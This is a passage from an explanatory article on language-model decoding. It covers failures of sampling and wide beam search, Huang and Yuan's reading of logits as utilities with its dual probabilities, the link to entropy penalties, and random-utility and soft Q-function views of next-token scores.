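Zhang and colleagues then built a decoder that treats the model's probabilities more consistently than ordinary temperature sampling. It applies the temperature to whole outputs instead of single tokens, and it discards outputs more probable than the point where quality peaks. Even after this filtering, it did poorly against the usual token-by-token methods. Nucleus sampling gave the best text in their comparison when quality mattered more than variety.

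### Huang and Yuan's experiment

Huang and Yuan reproduced most of these effects in a single model, so differences between models could not be the cause. They trained a 60-million-parameter translation network on WMT'14, a standard benchmark of 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, and applied many decoding rules to the network. The probabilities in the table are averages on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where −6.3 means about one in 2 million.

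| Output | BLEU | log₁₀ probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 5.4 | −62.2 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 23.2 | −7.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6 | −6.3 |
| Beam of 16 | 27.1 | −5.6 |
| Beam of 256 | 21.5 | −5.1 |
| Beam of 1024 | 8.6 | −4.2 |
| Empty output | 0.0 | −4.3 |
| Human translation | 42.5 | −18.4 |

Translations improve as their probability rises, from pure sampling up to beam search with a width of 16. Beyond that width, more probable translations are worse, and the widest beam produces outputs about as probable as an empty translation.

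The human translations are typically a trillion times less probable than the greedy ones. This is less serious than it looks, because people can translate a sentence in many ways and each version may deserve only a small share of the probability. The probability of empty output, about one in 20,000, is harder to justify. At that rate, the training data would contain more than 200 empty translations, but Huang and Yuan report that it contained none.

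Pure sampling fails just as clearly. A draw from the true distribution would be another human translation, so it should score about as well as one. Huang and Yuan estimated that score at 42.5 by taking 500 test sentences that have ten extra human translations and scoring one person's version against another's. The comparison is approximate because the machine scores come from the full test set, but that difference could not explain why sampled translations scored only 5.4. Sampled translations should also have the same average log-probability as human ones, but they differ by 44 orders of magnitude.

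Because BLEU rewards matching words, Huang and Yuan checked the results with COMET, a neural network that scores translations and depends less on exact wording. Greedy decoding scored 0.71, the beam of 1024 scored 0.53 and pure sampling scored 0.38. These results are harder to interpret because they trained the translation model with 10% label smoothing, which is usual for this model but means that the true probabilities did not minimize the loss.

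They repeated the experiment with Chinese–English translation and with summaries of news articles, which they scored with ROUGE.

| Output | Chinese–English, BLEU | log₁₀ probability | Summaries, ROUGE | log₁₀ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 8.3 | −46.3 | 21.1 | −91.5 |
| Greedy decoding | 22.6 | −8.5 | 29.1 | −11.6 |
| Beam of 4 | 23.4 | −7.9 | 29.6 | −8.5 |
| Beam of 1024 | 11.9 | −5.9 | 20.1 | −5.9 |
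| Human text | 41.8 | −35.2 | – | −85.7 |

Greedy decoding and the narrow beam again do best, but the failures are milder, especially for summaries. There, pure sampling scores slightly higher than the widest beam. Sampled and human summaries are also much closer in probability than sampled and human translations in either language pair, though the sampled summaries still score eight points below those from greedy decoding.

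### Larger and newer models

Empty modes persist in larger models. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) adapted Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search to models with 7 billion parameters and ran it on 1,000 instructions. With the base model LLaMA-7B, the mode was empty for 70.7% of them. The rate was only 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions and replies.

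Some of the other modes were no better. Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the instructions, Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. LLaMA's non-empty modes came mostly from factual questions with a single answer, while Alpaca and Guanaco had empty modes mainly for open-ended requests. The effect has therefore shrunk where training data always contained a full reply, but it remains where many replies would be acceptable. These models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the result may not carry over to the largest models.

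The evidence on wide beams is mixed. *Salute the Classic* (2024) revisited Koehn and Knowles's challenges with a version of Meta's Llama 2 fine-tuned to translate. When the model translated from German to English, wider beams raised its BLEU score and made little difference to its COMET score, so the curse did not appear at the beam sizes tested. But *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that a multilingual system's BLEU score fell significantly as the beam grew, because more of the output was in the wrong language.

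*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) found a similar fault in Command R, a general-purpose language model from Cohere. For languages outside the Indo-European family, when a prompt in one language asked for an answer in another, the share of responses in the right language fell from 73.9% with greedy decoding to 65.6% with a beam size of 10. Beam search at its best setting still did better than nucleus sampling on this test.

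Few developers now use beams wide enough to reveal the old problem. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a beam of 2 to 5 is usually sufficient. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested two current translation models on up to 124 target languages and found that the best beam size varied greatly by language. But they tested no beam wider than 7, because earlier work had shown that very wide beams do badly.

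Reasoning tasks give a more direct test. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search with three 7-billion-parameter models on 5,975 questions from ten fields. When the search ranked partial answers by the model's own probabilities, no wider beam improved on a beam width of 1. When it ranked them with a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps, much wider beams were useful. More search can therefore help if the score it maximises tracks correctness closely enough.

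Current practice gives only indirect evidence about pure sampling. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models*, sampling is now more common than beam search for open-ended text because its output is more varied. But Yoshida and colleagues point out that the usual sampling methods cut off improbable tokens or lower the temperature. These restrictions leave out most of the rare tokens that pure sampling would draw, so the popularity of restricted sampling doesn't show that the full distribution now produces coherent text. For translation with language models, *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that beam search with a beam of 5 was slower than restricted sampling but consistently better.

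## The utility reading: training as learning a preference order

Huang and Yuan took the failures in text generation as a reason to give up the probability reading. They proposed that a network trained by maximum likelihood is an ordinal utility function, which only ranks the possible next tokens. Greedy decoding would then be the natural way to use the network, and there would be no reason to expect good results from sampling its softmax probabilities or searching for the most probable whole output.

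### Scores that only rank

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so greedy decoding produces the same text without it. Huang and Yuan write the logits as Q, the usual symbol for a Q-function. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and reward, a Q-function scores each possible next action in a situation so that always taking the highest-scored action gives a good overall result. Huang and Yuan also suggest dropping the word "logit", since it implies that the score is the logarithm of something else.

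Economists can rarely measure how much a person values something, but they can observe the person's choices, so they came to infer ordinal utilities from those. Huang and Yuan see training text in the same way. At each position the writer or translator chose one token, and the text doesn't show how close the alternatives came to being chosen. Researchers call learning from such examples, without a reward signal, imitation learning.

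*Lagrangian Method for Q-Function Learning (with Applications to Machine Translation)* (Huang, 2022) was a forerunner of this idea. It derives an imitation-learning algorithm for Q-functions from the Bellman equation and applies it to a translation benchmark. The Bellman equation is the standard condition that links the value of an action to the value of the best action after it. The 2023 proposal goes further by treating ordinary maximum likelihood training as a way of learning a Q-function.

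If the scores only rank next tokens, bad samples and empty modes aren't paradoxical. But this reading doesn't explain why maximum likelihood produces scores that work so well with greedy decoding. Huang and Yuan try to explain that without mentioning probability estimates.

### From the likelihood to a new objective

Take one position in the training text. Let Q_a be the score of token a, P_a its softmax probability, and y the token that actually came. The log-likelihood is

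$$\log P_y = Q_y - \log \sum_a e^{Q_a}$$

Training follows the gradient of this quantity, written ∇, which lists how fast it changes with each parameter of the network. The gradient of the second term is an average of the scores' gradients, weighted by the softmax probabilities, so

$$\nabla \log P_y = \nabla Q_y - \sum_a P_a \nabla Q_a$$

A training step raises the observed token's score and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's softmax probability. In the textbook example with four tokens, suppose the text continued with "the" and training could adjust each score directly. The step would raise "the" by 0.67 units and lower "all" by 0.44, "your" by 0.15 and "that" by 0.08.

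Huang and Yuan noticed that this is nearly the gradient of a simpler quantity:

$$J = Q_y - \sum_a P_a Q_a$$

J is the score of the observed token minus the average score under softmax. It is called the maximum advantage over Boltzmann exploration, or MABE, after the reinforcement-learning term for picking actions at random with softmax probabilities. The average score in the textbook example is 0.80, so J is 0.40 if the text continues with "all" and −1.30 if it continues with "that". The softmax probabilities in J describe only how an imaginary random chooser would behave, and J measures how far the observed token's score exceeds that chooser's average.

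The two gradients differ because changing the parameters also changes the weights P_a in the average. Huang and Yuan's Proposition 1 gives the difference exactly. For each parameter w of the network,

$$\frac{\partial \log P_y}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial w} + \text{cov}\left(Q, \frac{\partial Q}{\partial w}\right)$$

where the covariance is over tokens drawn with softmax probabilities. It is positive if raising the parameter tends to raise high scores more than low ones. For a whole output, one adds up the covariances from all positions.

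Huang and Yuan expected this term to matter little in a large network, because a token's score should have only a weak correlation with its sensitivity to any one of millions of parameters. They tested the idea with a family of training methods called MABE(λ), which multiply the covariance by a number λ:

$$\text{training direction} = \nabla J + \lambda \, \text{cov}(Q, \nabla Q)$$

This is maximum likelihood when λ = 1 and optimises J when λ = 0. Huang and Yuan saw no principled interpretation of other values and used them only to measure how much the covariance affects the result.

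### Greedy quality across the family

They trained networks with five values of λ on the same two translation tasks (100,000 steps) and summarisation task (50,000 steps) as before. The table gives greedy decoding scores at the last checkpoint, averaged over four runs for translation and two for summarisation.

| λ | English–German, BLEU | Chinese–English, BLEU | Summaries, ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
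| −2 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 29.4 |
| −1 | 25.5 | 22.7 | 29.4 |
| 0 (optimises J) | 25.5 | 23.0 | 29.1 |
| 1 (maximum likelihood) | 25.3 | 22.1 | 28.1 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 23.3 | 28.5 |

The scores hardly depend on λ, and the learning curves were similar from early in training, though λ = 2 started more slowly in translation. In English–German the scores span only 0.3 points, and the J-trained network's score moved by 0.4 points between two neighbouring checkpoints. In Chinese–English, maximum likelihood did worst and λ = 2 did best, so the scores don't rise or fall steadily with λ. The clearest gap is in summarisation, where maximum likelihood was about one point behind J at each of the last three checkpoints, but this is based on two runs.

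Huang and Yuan concluded that maximum likelihood is one member of a family of Q-learning methods. They analysed J instead of the likelihood because the covariance seemed to make no difference.

### Theorem 2 and the dual probability

Their main theoretical result, Theorem 2, concerns a single decision in which training can set each token's score independently. Let T_a be the true probability of token a, and let Q̄ be the average score under softmax. At the scores that maximise the expected value of J,

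$$T_a = P_a \,(1 + Q_a - \bar{Q})$$

for every token. The theorem also guarantees that the best-scored token is one that can really occur, and that its score is more than 1 above the score of every token that can't. Greedy decoding with these scores therefore never picks an impossible token. Huang and Yuan call such a Q-function optimal.

The equation also converts scores back into probabilities. Huang and Yuan call the result the dual probability and suggest that it is a better probability estimate than softmax. Trained networks never reach the exact optimum, so the formula can give negative numbers. They clip its values to the range from 0 to 1 and then divide by the total. For the textbook example it gives:

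| Next token | Score minus average | Softmax probability | Dual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| your | −0.70 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| that | −1.30 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Tokens with above-average scores gain probability and the others lose it. A token whose score is more than 1 below the average gets a probability of exactly zero.

In Huang and Yuan's experiments, dual probabilities greatly improved the two decoding methods that had failed.

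| Decoding | English–German, BLEU | Chinese–English, BLEU | Summaries, ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, softmax | 5.4 | 8.3 | 21.1 |
| Sampling, dual | 20.0 | 17.7 | 27.9 |
| Beam of 1024, softmax | 8.6 | 11.9 | 20.1 |
| Beam of 1024, dual | 25.9 | 21.1 | 27.1 |
| Greedy | 25.6 | 22.6 | 29.1 |

Scores on the neural metric COMET followed the same pattern. In English–German, they rose from 0.38 to 0.67 for sampling and from 0.53 to 0.72 for the wide beam, compared with 0.71 for greedy decoding. The empty translation got a dual probability of exactly zero for 2,736 of the 2,737 test sentences.

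The wide beam no longer causes a disastrous drop in scores, but it still doesn't clearly help. In English–German it now slightly beats greedy decoding but still trails an ordinary softmax beam of 16, which scored 27.1. In the other two tasks it remains 1.5 to 2 points below greedy decoding.

The dual probabilities also fail badly as predictions. Huang and Yuan report that 2,614 of the 2,737 human-written reference translations get zero probability, so the log loss is infinite on 96% of the test set. They point out that most tokens in the references get reasonable dual probabilities, but a single zero makes the whole product zero. If the references had 25 tokens each and the zeros fell independently, roughly one token in eight would have to be a zero for this to happen. Softmax can't fail in this way because it gives every token a positive probability, though Huang and Yuan take the result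 as a sign that probability-based methods are fragile in general.

### The same objective as a confidence penalty

J has a simpler description than Proposition 1 suggests. The entropy of the softmax distribution, H, equals log Σ e^{Q_a} minus the average score Q̄. Adding this to the log-likelihood cancels the logarithm of the sum:

$$\log P_y + H = Q_y - \log \sum_a e^{Q_a} + \log \sum_a e^{Q_a} - \bar{Q} = Q_y - \bar{Q} = J$$

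So J is the ordinary log-likelihood plus a bonus for spreading probability widely. The covariance in Proposition 1 is the negative of the entropy's gradient, so MABE(λ) maximises the log-likelihood plus (1 − λ) times the entropy. With λ = −2 the bonus has a weight of 3, and with λ = 2 it becomes a penalty on spreading.

Researchers had already used this objective for years. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), whom Huang and Yuan don't cite, added β times the entropy to the log-likelihood and called it a confidence penalty. J is this objective with β = 1. They meant the penalty to correct a probability model that had become overconfident on its training data. They also published the same expression for the entropy's gradient.

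The earlier experiments agree with Huang and Yuan's greedy results. Pereyra and colleagues tested the penalty on WMT'14 English–German translation with a beam of 12, and β = 2.5 worked best, which corresponds to λ = −1.5. They trained networks with and without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. With dropout, which Huang and Yuan also used, BLEU was 23.4 with or without the penalty. Without dropout, the penalty raised BLEU from 21.2 to 22.5.

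Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, tuned the weight of the penalty more finely on three translation tasks, with a beam size of 5. The table's last two columns show the average entropy of the softmax outputs as a share of the maximum, which a model reaches when it gives every token the same probability.

| Task | Best β | BLEU without penalty | BLEU with penalty | Entropy without | Entropy with |
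|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT'14 German–English | 0.28 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 11% | 55% |
| IWSLT'14 German–English | 0.76 | 35.7 | 37.5 | 10% | 81% |
| TED talks, French–English | 0.95 | 35.2 | 37.4 | 15% | 86% |

The French–English system comes close to training on J itself. It scores two points higher on translation than the system trained by maximum likelihood alone, but its softmax outputs are far closer to uniform. So two networks that both translate well with a narrow beam may still have learned very different probabilities.

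### The optimum with one right token

A two-token example shows why J makes the softmax outputs so flat. Suppose one token is always right and the other always wrong, and let d be the gap between their scores. If P is the softmax probability of the right token, J simplifies to (1 − P) × d.

| Gap d | Softmax probability of the right token | J | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.00 | −0.69 |
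| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | −0.31 |
| 1.28 | 78% | 0.28 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.24 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.03 | −0.01 |

The log-likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so maximum likelihood pushes the right token's probability towards 100%. But J peaks at a gap of about 1.28. Beyond that, the imaginary random chooser picks the right token so often that the demonstrated choice has little advantage over it.

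Theorem 2 gives the peak exactly. The wrong token has a true probability of zero, so its score must be exactly 1 below the average. The average lies P × d above the wrong token's score, which means that P × d = 1. Since P = e^d / (e^d + 1), this becomes

$$(d - 1)\, e^d = 1$$

and d = 1.278. Softmax then gives the right token 1/1.278, or 78%, and leaves 22% on the wrong one. The dual formula recovers the truth: 0.782 × (1 + 0.218 × 1.278) = 1 for the right token and 0.218 × (1 − 1) = 0 for the wrong one.

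Real vocabularies are much larger. Huang and Yuan's English–German system had 37,000 tokens, and they hold that a translation has essentially one right answer. With one right token and 36,999 wrong ones, the condition P × d = 1 still holds, but now P = e^d / (e^d + 36,999), so

$$(d - 1)\, e^d = 36{,}999$$

The solution is d = 8.503, which gives the right token a probability of 1/8.503, or 11.8%. Direct substitution confirms this, since e^8.503 is about 4,930, and 4,930 / (4,930 + 36,999) is 11.8%. Each wrong token has a probability of only about one in 42,000, but there are 36,999 of them, so a softmax sample would be wrong 88.2% of the time. Greedy decoding would be right every time, because the right token is nearly 5,000 times as probable as any other. The dual formula again gives 1 for the right token and 0 for the rest.

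The entropy of this ideal solution is 92% of the maximum, close to the 86% that Meister and colleagues measured in their French–English system. Real networks with a strong entropy bonus seem to approach the flat outputs that the calculation predicts.

The covariance therefore cannot be ignored in general. At the optimum of J, the gradient of J is zero, so by Proposition 1 the likelihood gradient consists entirely of the covariance. Its effect on any single parameter may be tiny, as Huang and Yuan argued, but training changes a network's outputs through many tiny adjustments at once. Early in training, the scores are nearly equal, so the covariance is small, which may partly explain why the learning curves began alike.

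A penalty that makes the optimum too flat can still improve the probabilities in practice. Pereyra and colleagues trained a language model for 55 passes over a small collection of English text. A penalty with β = 2 lowered its perplexity on test data from 78.4 to 74.7, so its softmax probabilities were better. The original network had presumably become overconfident, and the penalty reduced that overconfidence. With enough data and a large enough network, the same penalty would make the outputs flatter than the true probabilities.

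### Why greedy scores can't decide the question

The coin that lands heads 70% of the time shows how the whole MABE(λ) family can agree on decisions and disagree on probabilities. For any λ, the best scores satisfy

$$T_a = P_a \,\big(1 + (1 - \lambda)(Q_a - \bar{Q})\big)$$

Solving this for the coin gives the following softmax forecasts.

| λ | Softmax forecast of heads | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|
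| 2 | 90% | heads |
| 1 (maximum likelihood) | 70% | heads |
| 0 (optimises J) | 60% | heads |
| −1 | 57% | heads |
| −2 | 55% | heads |

All five would score the same on a test of the greedy choice alone. Only maximum likelihood gives the true probability, and sampling from the forecasts or checking their calibration would show the difference.

Meister and colleagues found this pattern in real translation systems. They trained many networks with different entropy bonuses on one of the German–English tasks, grouped them by the entropy of their outputs, and compared decoding methods on validation data.

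| Entropy, share of maximum | Greedy, BLEU | Beam of 10, BLEU | Pure sampling, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30% | 32.8 | 34.4 | 26.0 |
| 30–45% | 33.6 | 35.1 | 15.2 |
| 45–60% | 33.6 | 35.2 | 11.3 |
| 60–75% | 33.4 | 35.0 | 5.1 |
| 75–100% | 33.1 | 34.7 | 1.5 |

Greedy scores stay within one point, while sampling scores fall from 26.0 to 1.5. Huang and Yuan compared values of λ using only greedy scores, so their comparison could not have shown such a change.

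Greedy quality is stable because J and maximum likelihood rank the tokens in the same order. Write x_a for 1 + Q_a − Q̄, the factor in Theorem 2. The softmax probability P_a is a constant times e to the power of x_a, so at the optimum of J

$$T_a = \text{constant} \times x_a \, e^{x_a}$$

True probabilities can't be negative, so x_a can't be either, and the right-hand side always rises with x_a over that range. A token with a higher true probability therefore has a higher score, and tokens that can never occur all share the lowest score. Under maximum likelihood, the best scores are the logarithms of the true probabilities plus a constant, which gives the same order. The next table shows this for four tokens.

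| True probability | Score above the impossible token, under J | Softmax probability after J | Softmax probability after maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.41 | 43% | 60% |
| 30% | 1.03 | 29% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.55 | 18% | 10% |
| 0% | 0.00 | 10% | 0% |

Huang and Yuan's preference order thus ranks tokens by true probability. If greedy decoding works because it picks the most probable next token, the probability reading explains its success as well as the utility reading does. Theorem 2's guarantee against impossible tokens doesn't favour J either, since maximum likelihood at its optimum separates possible from impossible tokens by an unlimited margin.

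The theorem also doesn't guarantee the quality of whole outputs, because it covers one decision at a time. Applying it at every step shows only that greedy decoding builds an output that could have occurred. In the earlier toy model, where greedy decoding chose AA although BB was nearly twice as probable, the scores that maximise J would also rank A first and lead to AA. A Q-function in the usual sense would account for later steps. A repeated phrase may also be a possible continuation at each step, so the theorem gives no reason to expect greedy decoding to avoid the loops that Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2.

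Another difficulty with calling the scores ordinal is that J, the margin of 1 and the dual formula all depend on the scores' sizes as well as their order. Doubling the four textbook scores leaves their order unchanged but raises the dual probability of "all" from 0.60 to 0.76. Only greedy decoding treats the scores as ordinal, and the theory built around it requires score differences in a fixed unit, as softmax does.

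### Dual probabilities as a cut-off

The improvement in sampling also has an explanation that doesn't involve utilities. A score's distance from the average, Q_a − Q̄, is equal to log P_a + H, so the dual formula gives a token zero whenever

$$P_a < e^{-1-H} \approx 0.37 \, e^{-H}$$

Here e^{−H} is the probability each token would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy. The formula removes tokens that are improbable relative to e^{−H} and shifts the remaining probability towards the most probable ones.

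Removing improbable tokens is a standard way to improve samples. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, proposed a rule with a threshold of the same form, α × e^{−H}, where α is about 0.03. They arrived at it from the probability reading. A model incurs an infinite loss if it gives zero probability to a token that then occurs, so it learns to put a little probability on every token. They treat its output as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one, and the cut-off is meant to remove the uniform part.

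The two approaches fit together at the optimum of J, where every impossible token has probability exactly e^{−1−H}. The entropy bonus gives impossible tokens this probability during training, and the dual formula removes it afterwards.

Huang and Yuan's cut-off is about 12 times higher than the one Hewitt and colleagues use, and it can remove good tokens. After the words "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 96%. Even if the remaining 4% were spread evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the dual cut-off would be about 20%, so the formula would rule out "My name was". Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by removing a token only if its probability is also below a fixed threshold of about 0.0009. Such severe cuts could explain why the dual probabilities rejected so many human translations.

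Ordinary temperature sampling gives a useful comparison, because Huang and Yuan ran it on their maximum-likelihood networks.

| Sampling method | English–German, BLEU | Chinese–English, BLEU | Summaries, ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature 0.75 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 27.4 |
| Dual probabilities | 20.0 | 17.7 | 27.9 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 28.6 |

In all three tasks, dual sampling falls between the two temperatures. The dual formula needs no tuning, but changing the temperature produces larger gains and requires no theory of utility. In beam search, however, the dual formula also made the beam of 1024 work, where the zero for the end marker rules out the empty translation.

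Huang and Yuan describe the dual formula as a conversion for J-trained scores, but they don't make it entirely clear which networks they applied it to in the comparison with softmax. The softmax figures come from networks trained by maximum likelihood, while the dual formula is valid for scores that maximise J. If the dual figures came from J-trained networks, the experiment changed both the training and the formula. If they came from the maximum-likelihood networks, Theorem 2 doesn't justify using the formula, because maximum likelihood has a different optimum.

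### Limits and replies

Huang and Yuan acknowledge that their theory can't explain why a narrow beam beats greedy decoding, as it did in English–German by 27.1 to 25.6. Narrow beam search compares partial outputs by summing their token scores, but if the scores only rank single tokens, those sums shouldn't be expected to help. They play down the gain because it disappears as the beam widens. But a small beam gave better results in each of their three tasks, and Meister and colleagues saw gains of one to two points at every level of entropy.

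They describe clipping and rescaling as a somewhat arbitrary fix that may distort the dual probabilities. They took their training settings from earlier work on maximum likelihood, so J might do better with settings chosen for it. They tested only translation and summarisation and called for experiments on other tasks.

A reviewer of an earlier version objected that the networks had minimised the log loss of single tokens, not maximised the likelihood of whole outputs. Huang and Yuan answered that the two objectives differ only by a constant factor, because the log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. They are right, so the objection doesn't affect the theory.

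No one appears to have independently replicated the λ experiments or the dual probabilities, or published a reply. Huang and Yuan supplied their code, and a full run takes about 240 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so a replication would be affordable. The closest substitutes are the earlier experiments with confidence penalties. They support the finding that an entropy bonus does little harm to greedy decoding, but they didn't test the dual formula.

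## The view that the same scores are both utilities and log-probabilities

Huang and Yuan began with scores that only rank tokens, but their formulas depend on score differences in a fixed unit. Economists have long used a theory of choice in which utilities have such a unit and softmax probabilities follow from them. In this theory, the same scores can be both utilities and log-probabilities, so the choice between the two readings is partly false.

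### Random utility

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the relative chances of choosing two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee should still do so after water is added to the menu. It follows that each option has a fixed positive weight, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. Writing each weight as e to the power of a utility gives the softmax formula.

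The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula from utility maximisation in 1974. In his model, people choose the option with the highest utility, but an observer sees only part of it, and the rest looks like random noise. McFadden gave the noise a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Economists call the result the logit model.

To see why Gumbel noise leads to softmax, let u_a be the visible utility of option a, and let E_a be a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Then −log E_a has a Gumbel distribution, so the chooser takes the option with the highest u_a − log E_a, which is the option with the smallest E_a × e^{−u_a}. That product is the waiting time for an event with an average rate of e^{u_a}. Among several independent events of this kind, each occurs first with probability proportional to its rate, so the choice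 probabilities are the softmax of the utilities.

Suppose two options have utilities 2 and 1. Their rates are 7.39 and 2.72, so the chooser takes the better option 73% of the time and the worse one 27%. The chooser takes the worse option whenever the noise favours it by more than 1, the gap between the utilities.

An observer can also estimate differences in utility from choices. If someone chooses the first option 731 times in 1,000 and the second 269 times, the estimated difference is log(731/269), or 1.00, with a standard error of about 0.07. Fitting softmax by maximum likelihood does the same for many options at once. It recovers the differences between utilities, measured in units of the noise, but not their level, since 102 and 101 would produce the same choices as 2 and 1. The differences give more information than a ranking. Utilities of 20 and 10 rank the options the same way as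 2 and 1, but the chooser would take the second option only about 5 times in 100,000.

The chooser's inconsistency provides the information about the size of utility differences. Someone who always took the first option would reveal only that it was better, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the difference would grow towards infinity.

The exact sizes also depend on the assumed noise. Normally distributed noise with the same spread would turn the 73% into a gap of about 1.12. With a fixed list of options, the data can't show which noise assumption is right, because softmax can match any set of positive frequencies. Testing the assumption requires changing the list. In a well-known counterexample to Luce's rule, commuters split evenly between a car and a blue bus, and the bus company adds an identical red bus. The rule predicts a third for each, but half the commuters would presumably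 still drive. A language model's vocabulary is fixed during training, so training doesn't test the rule. Nucleus sampling relies on it, though, when it discards improbable tokens and keeps the ratios between the others.

For text, the noise stands for whatever affected the writer's choice but doesn't appear in the context. It can represent one writer who wavers or many writers with settled but different tastes, and the frequencies would be the same. Pure sampling is equivalent to greedy decoding on noisy scores, so software can sample by adding fresh Gumbel noise to every logit and picking the token with the highest total.

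### From single choices to whole outputs

Write Q for the logits at one position. The logarithm in the softmax formula has a name of its own, the log-sum-exp or soft value V:

$$V = \log \sum_a e^{Q_a}, \qquad \log P_a = Q_a - V$$

In the textbook example, the four logits have a soft value, V, of 2.01. The logit of "all" is 1.2, so its log-probability is 1.2 − 2.01 = −0.81, which corresponds to a probability of 0.44. Under random utility, V is also the expected utility of the best option with the noise included, apart from a constant of about 0.58. V is higher than the largest logit because the noise may make one of the other tokens the best.

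In a sequence, choosing a token also determines which choices come later. Let s be the text so far, s + a the same text with token a added, and r the reward for adding it. A soft Q-function satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s + a)$$

For the end marker, which has no successor, Q equals r. For other tokens, rearranging gives r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s + a), so one can compute a reward from a network's scores at two successive positions.

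Blondel, Sander and colleagues derived this equation from the product rule of probability in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (2025). An energy-based model gives each whole output a single score R, which serves as a reward, and makes the output's probability proportional to e^R. Converting scores to probabilities requires a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens and 20 positions, there are about 10⁹¹ possible outputs, which is why such models are rarely used for language. Energy-based models also describe the optimum of common kinds of preference training, which add a reward to a model's log-probabilities.

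Blondel and colleagues proved that the two kinds of model correspond one to one. Any set of rewards for whole outputs, however one splits it among the tokens, has a matching set of next-token scores that gives each output the same probability as the rewards do. One finds these scores by working backwards from the last token with the soft Bellman equation. This can be done by hand for the earlier toy model, in which greedy decoding chose AA although BB was the most probable output.

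| First token | Probabilities of its two outputs | Sum | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.260 and 0.250 | 0.51 | 0.260 |
| B | 0.005 and 0.485 | 0.49 | 0.485 |

If R is the log-probability of each output, the soft Q-function scores the first tokens by the logarithms of the sums, so A comes out slightly ahead. An ordinary Q-function assumes the best choice at every later step, so it would use the larger value in each row and prefer B. Next-token scores therefore take the future into account, but they count all possible continuations, good and bad, in proportion to their probability. As a result, greedy decoding can miss the most probable output even when the scores are perfect.

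Critics of next-token training, including Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), had argued that it is short-sighted and leads to failures in planning. Blondel and colleagues reply that the lowest achievable log loss is the same for a next-token model as for an energy-based one, and that reaching it requires the right value for every possible future. They attribute failures to networks that don't reach this minimum. For those networks, they bound the KL divergence between the two models by 2T times the largest error in any score, where T is the maximum length in tokens. With 100 tokens and no error above 0.01, the bound is 2, which is loose because it would allow the two models' probabilities for an output to differ by an average factor of about 7.

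Blondel and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic language models small enough to compute the full sum. A next-token network and an energy-based network reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. The scores also agreed after conversion. These tests confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about large models. Blondel and colleagues concede that their equivalence ignores training and approximation errors. They add that a next-token network's task may be harder, since it must estimate the value of all continuations from the preceding text alone.

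### Learning rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from examples of behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them. For instance, a taxi driver's routes might show how she weighs time against tolls. The most common version assumes that the expert, here the driver, maximises reward plus entropy. The entropy term rewards her for spreading her choices over good options instead of always taking the best, and her optimal behaviour is the softmax of a soft Q-function.

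Earlier methods usually trained separate models of the reward and the behaviour, often in competition with each other, which made training unstable. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) trains only a Q-function. Softmax turns it into behaviour, and the rearranged Bellman equation turns it into rewards. The paper proves that this training problem has a single optimum, provided that it includes a penalty on the rewards. In control tasks and Atari games, the learned rewards were highly correlated with the real ones. This comparison was possible because somebody had written down a reward for those environments, whereas ordinary text has no such reward.

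*Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (2022) applied the idea to text generation. In teacher forcing, the usual way to train a language model, the model predicts each token from the real preceding tokens rather than its own output. The paper proves that this training method is equivalent to a maximum-likelihood form of inverse reinforcement learning.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, made a stronger claim about existing language models. They took a version of the IQ-Learn objective that needs only a fixed set of demonstrations:

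$$\text{choose } Q \text{ to maximise } \sum_t \big[ Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t) \big]$$

Each term is the log-probability of the observed token, so this is the ordinary training objective in different notation. They conclude in Proposition 1 that the logits of any model trained this way already solve the inverse problem. They call the resulting reward endogenous because it comes from inside the model.

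Adding up these rewards over a complete output y for a prompt x gives a simple result. Each reward equals log P(y_t) + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}), and all the soft values except the one at the start cancel:

$$\sum_t r(s_t, y_t) = \log P(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

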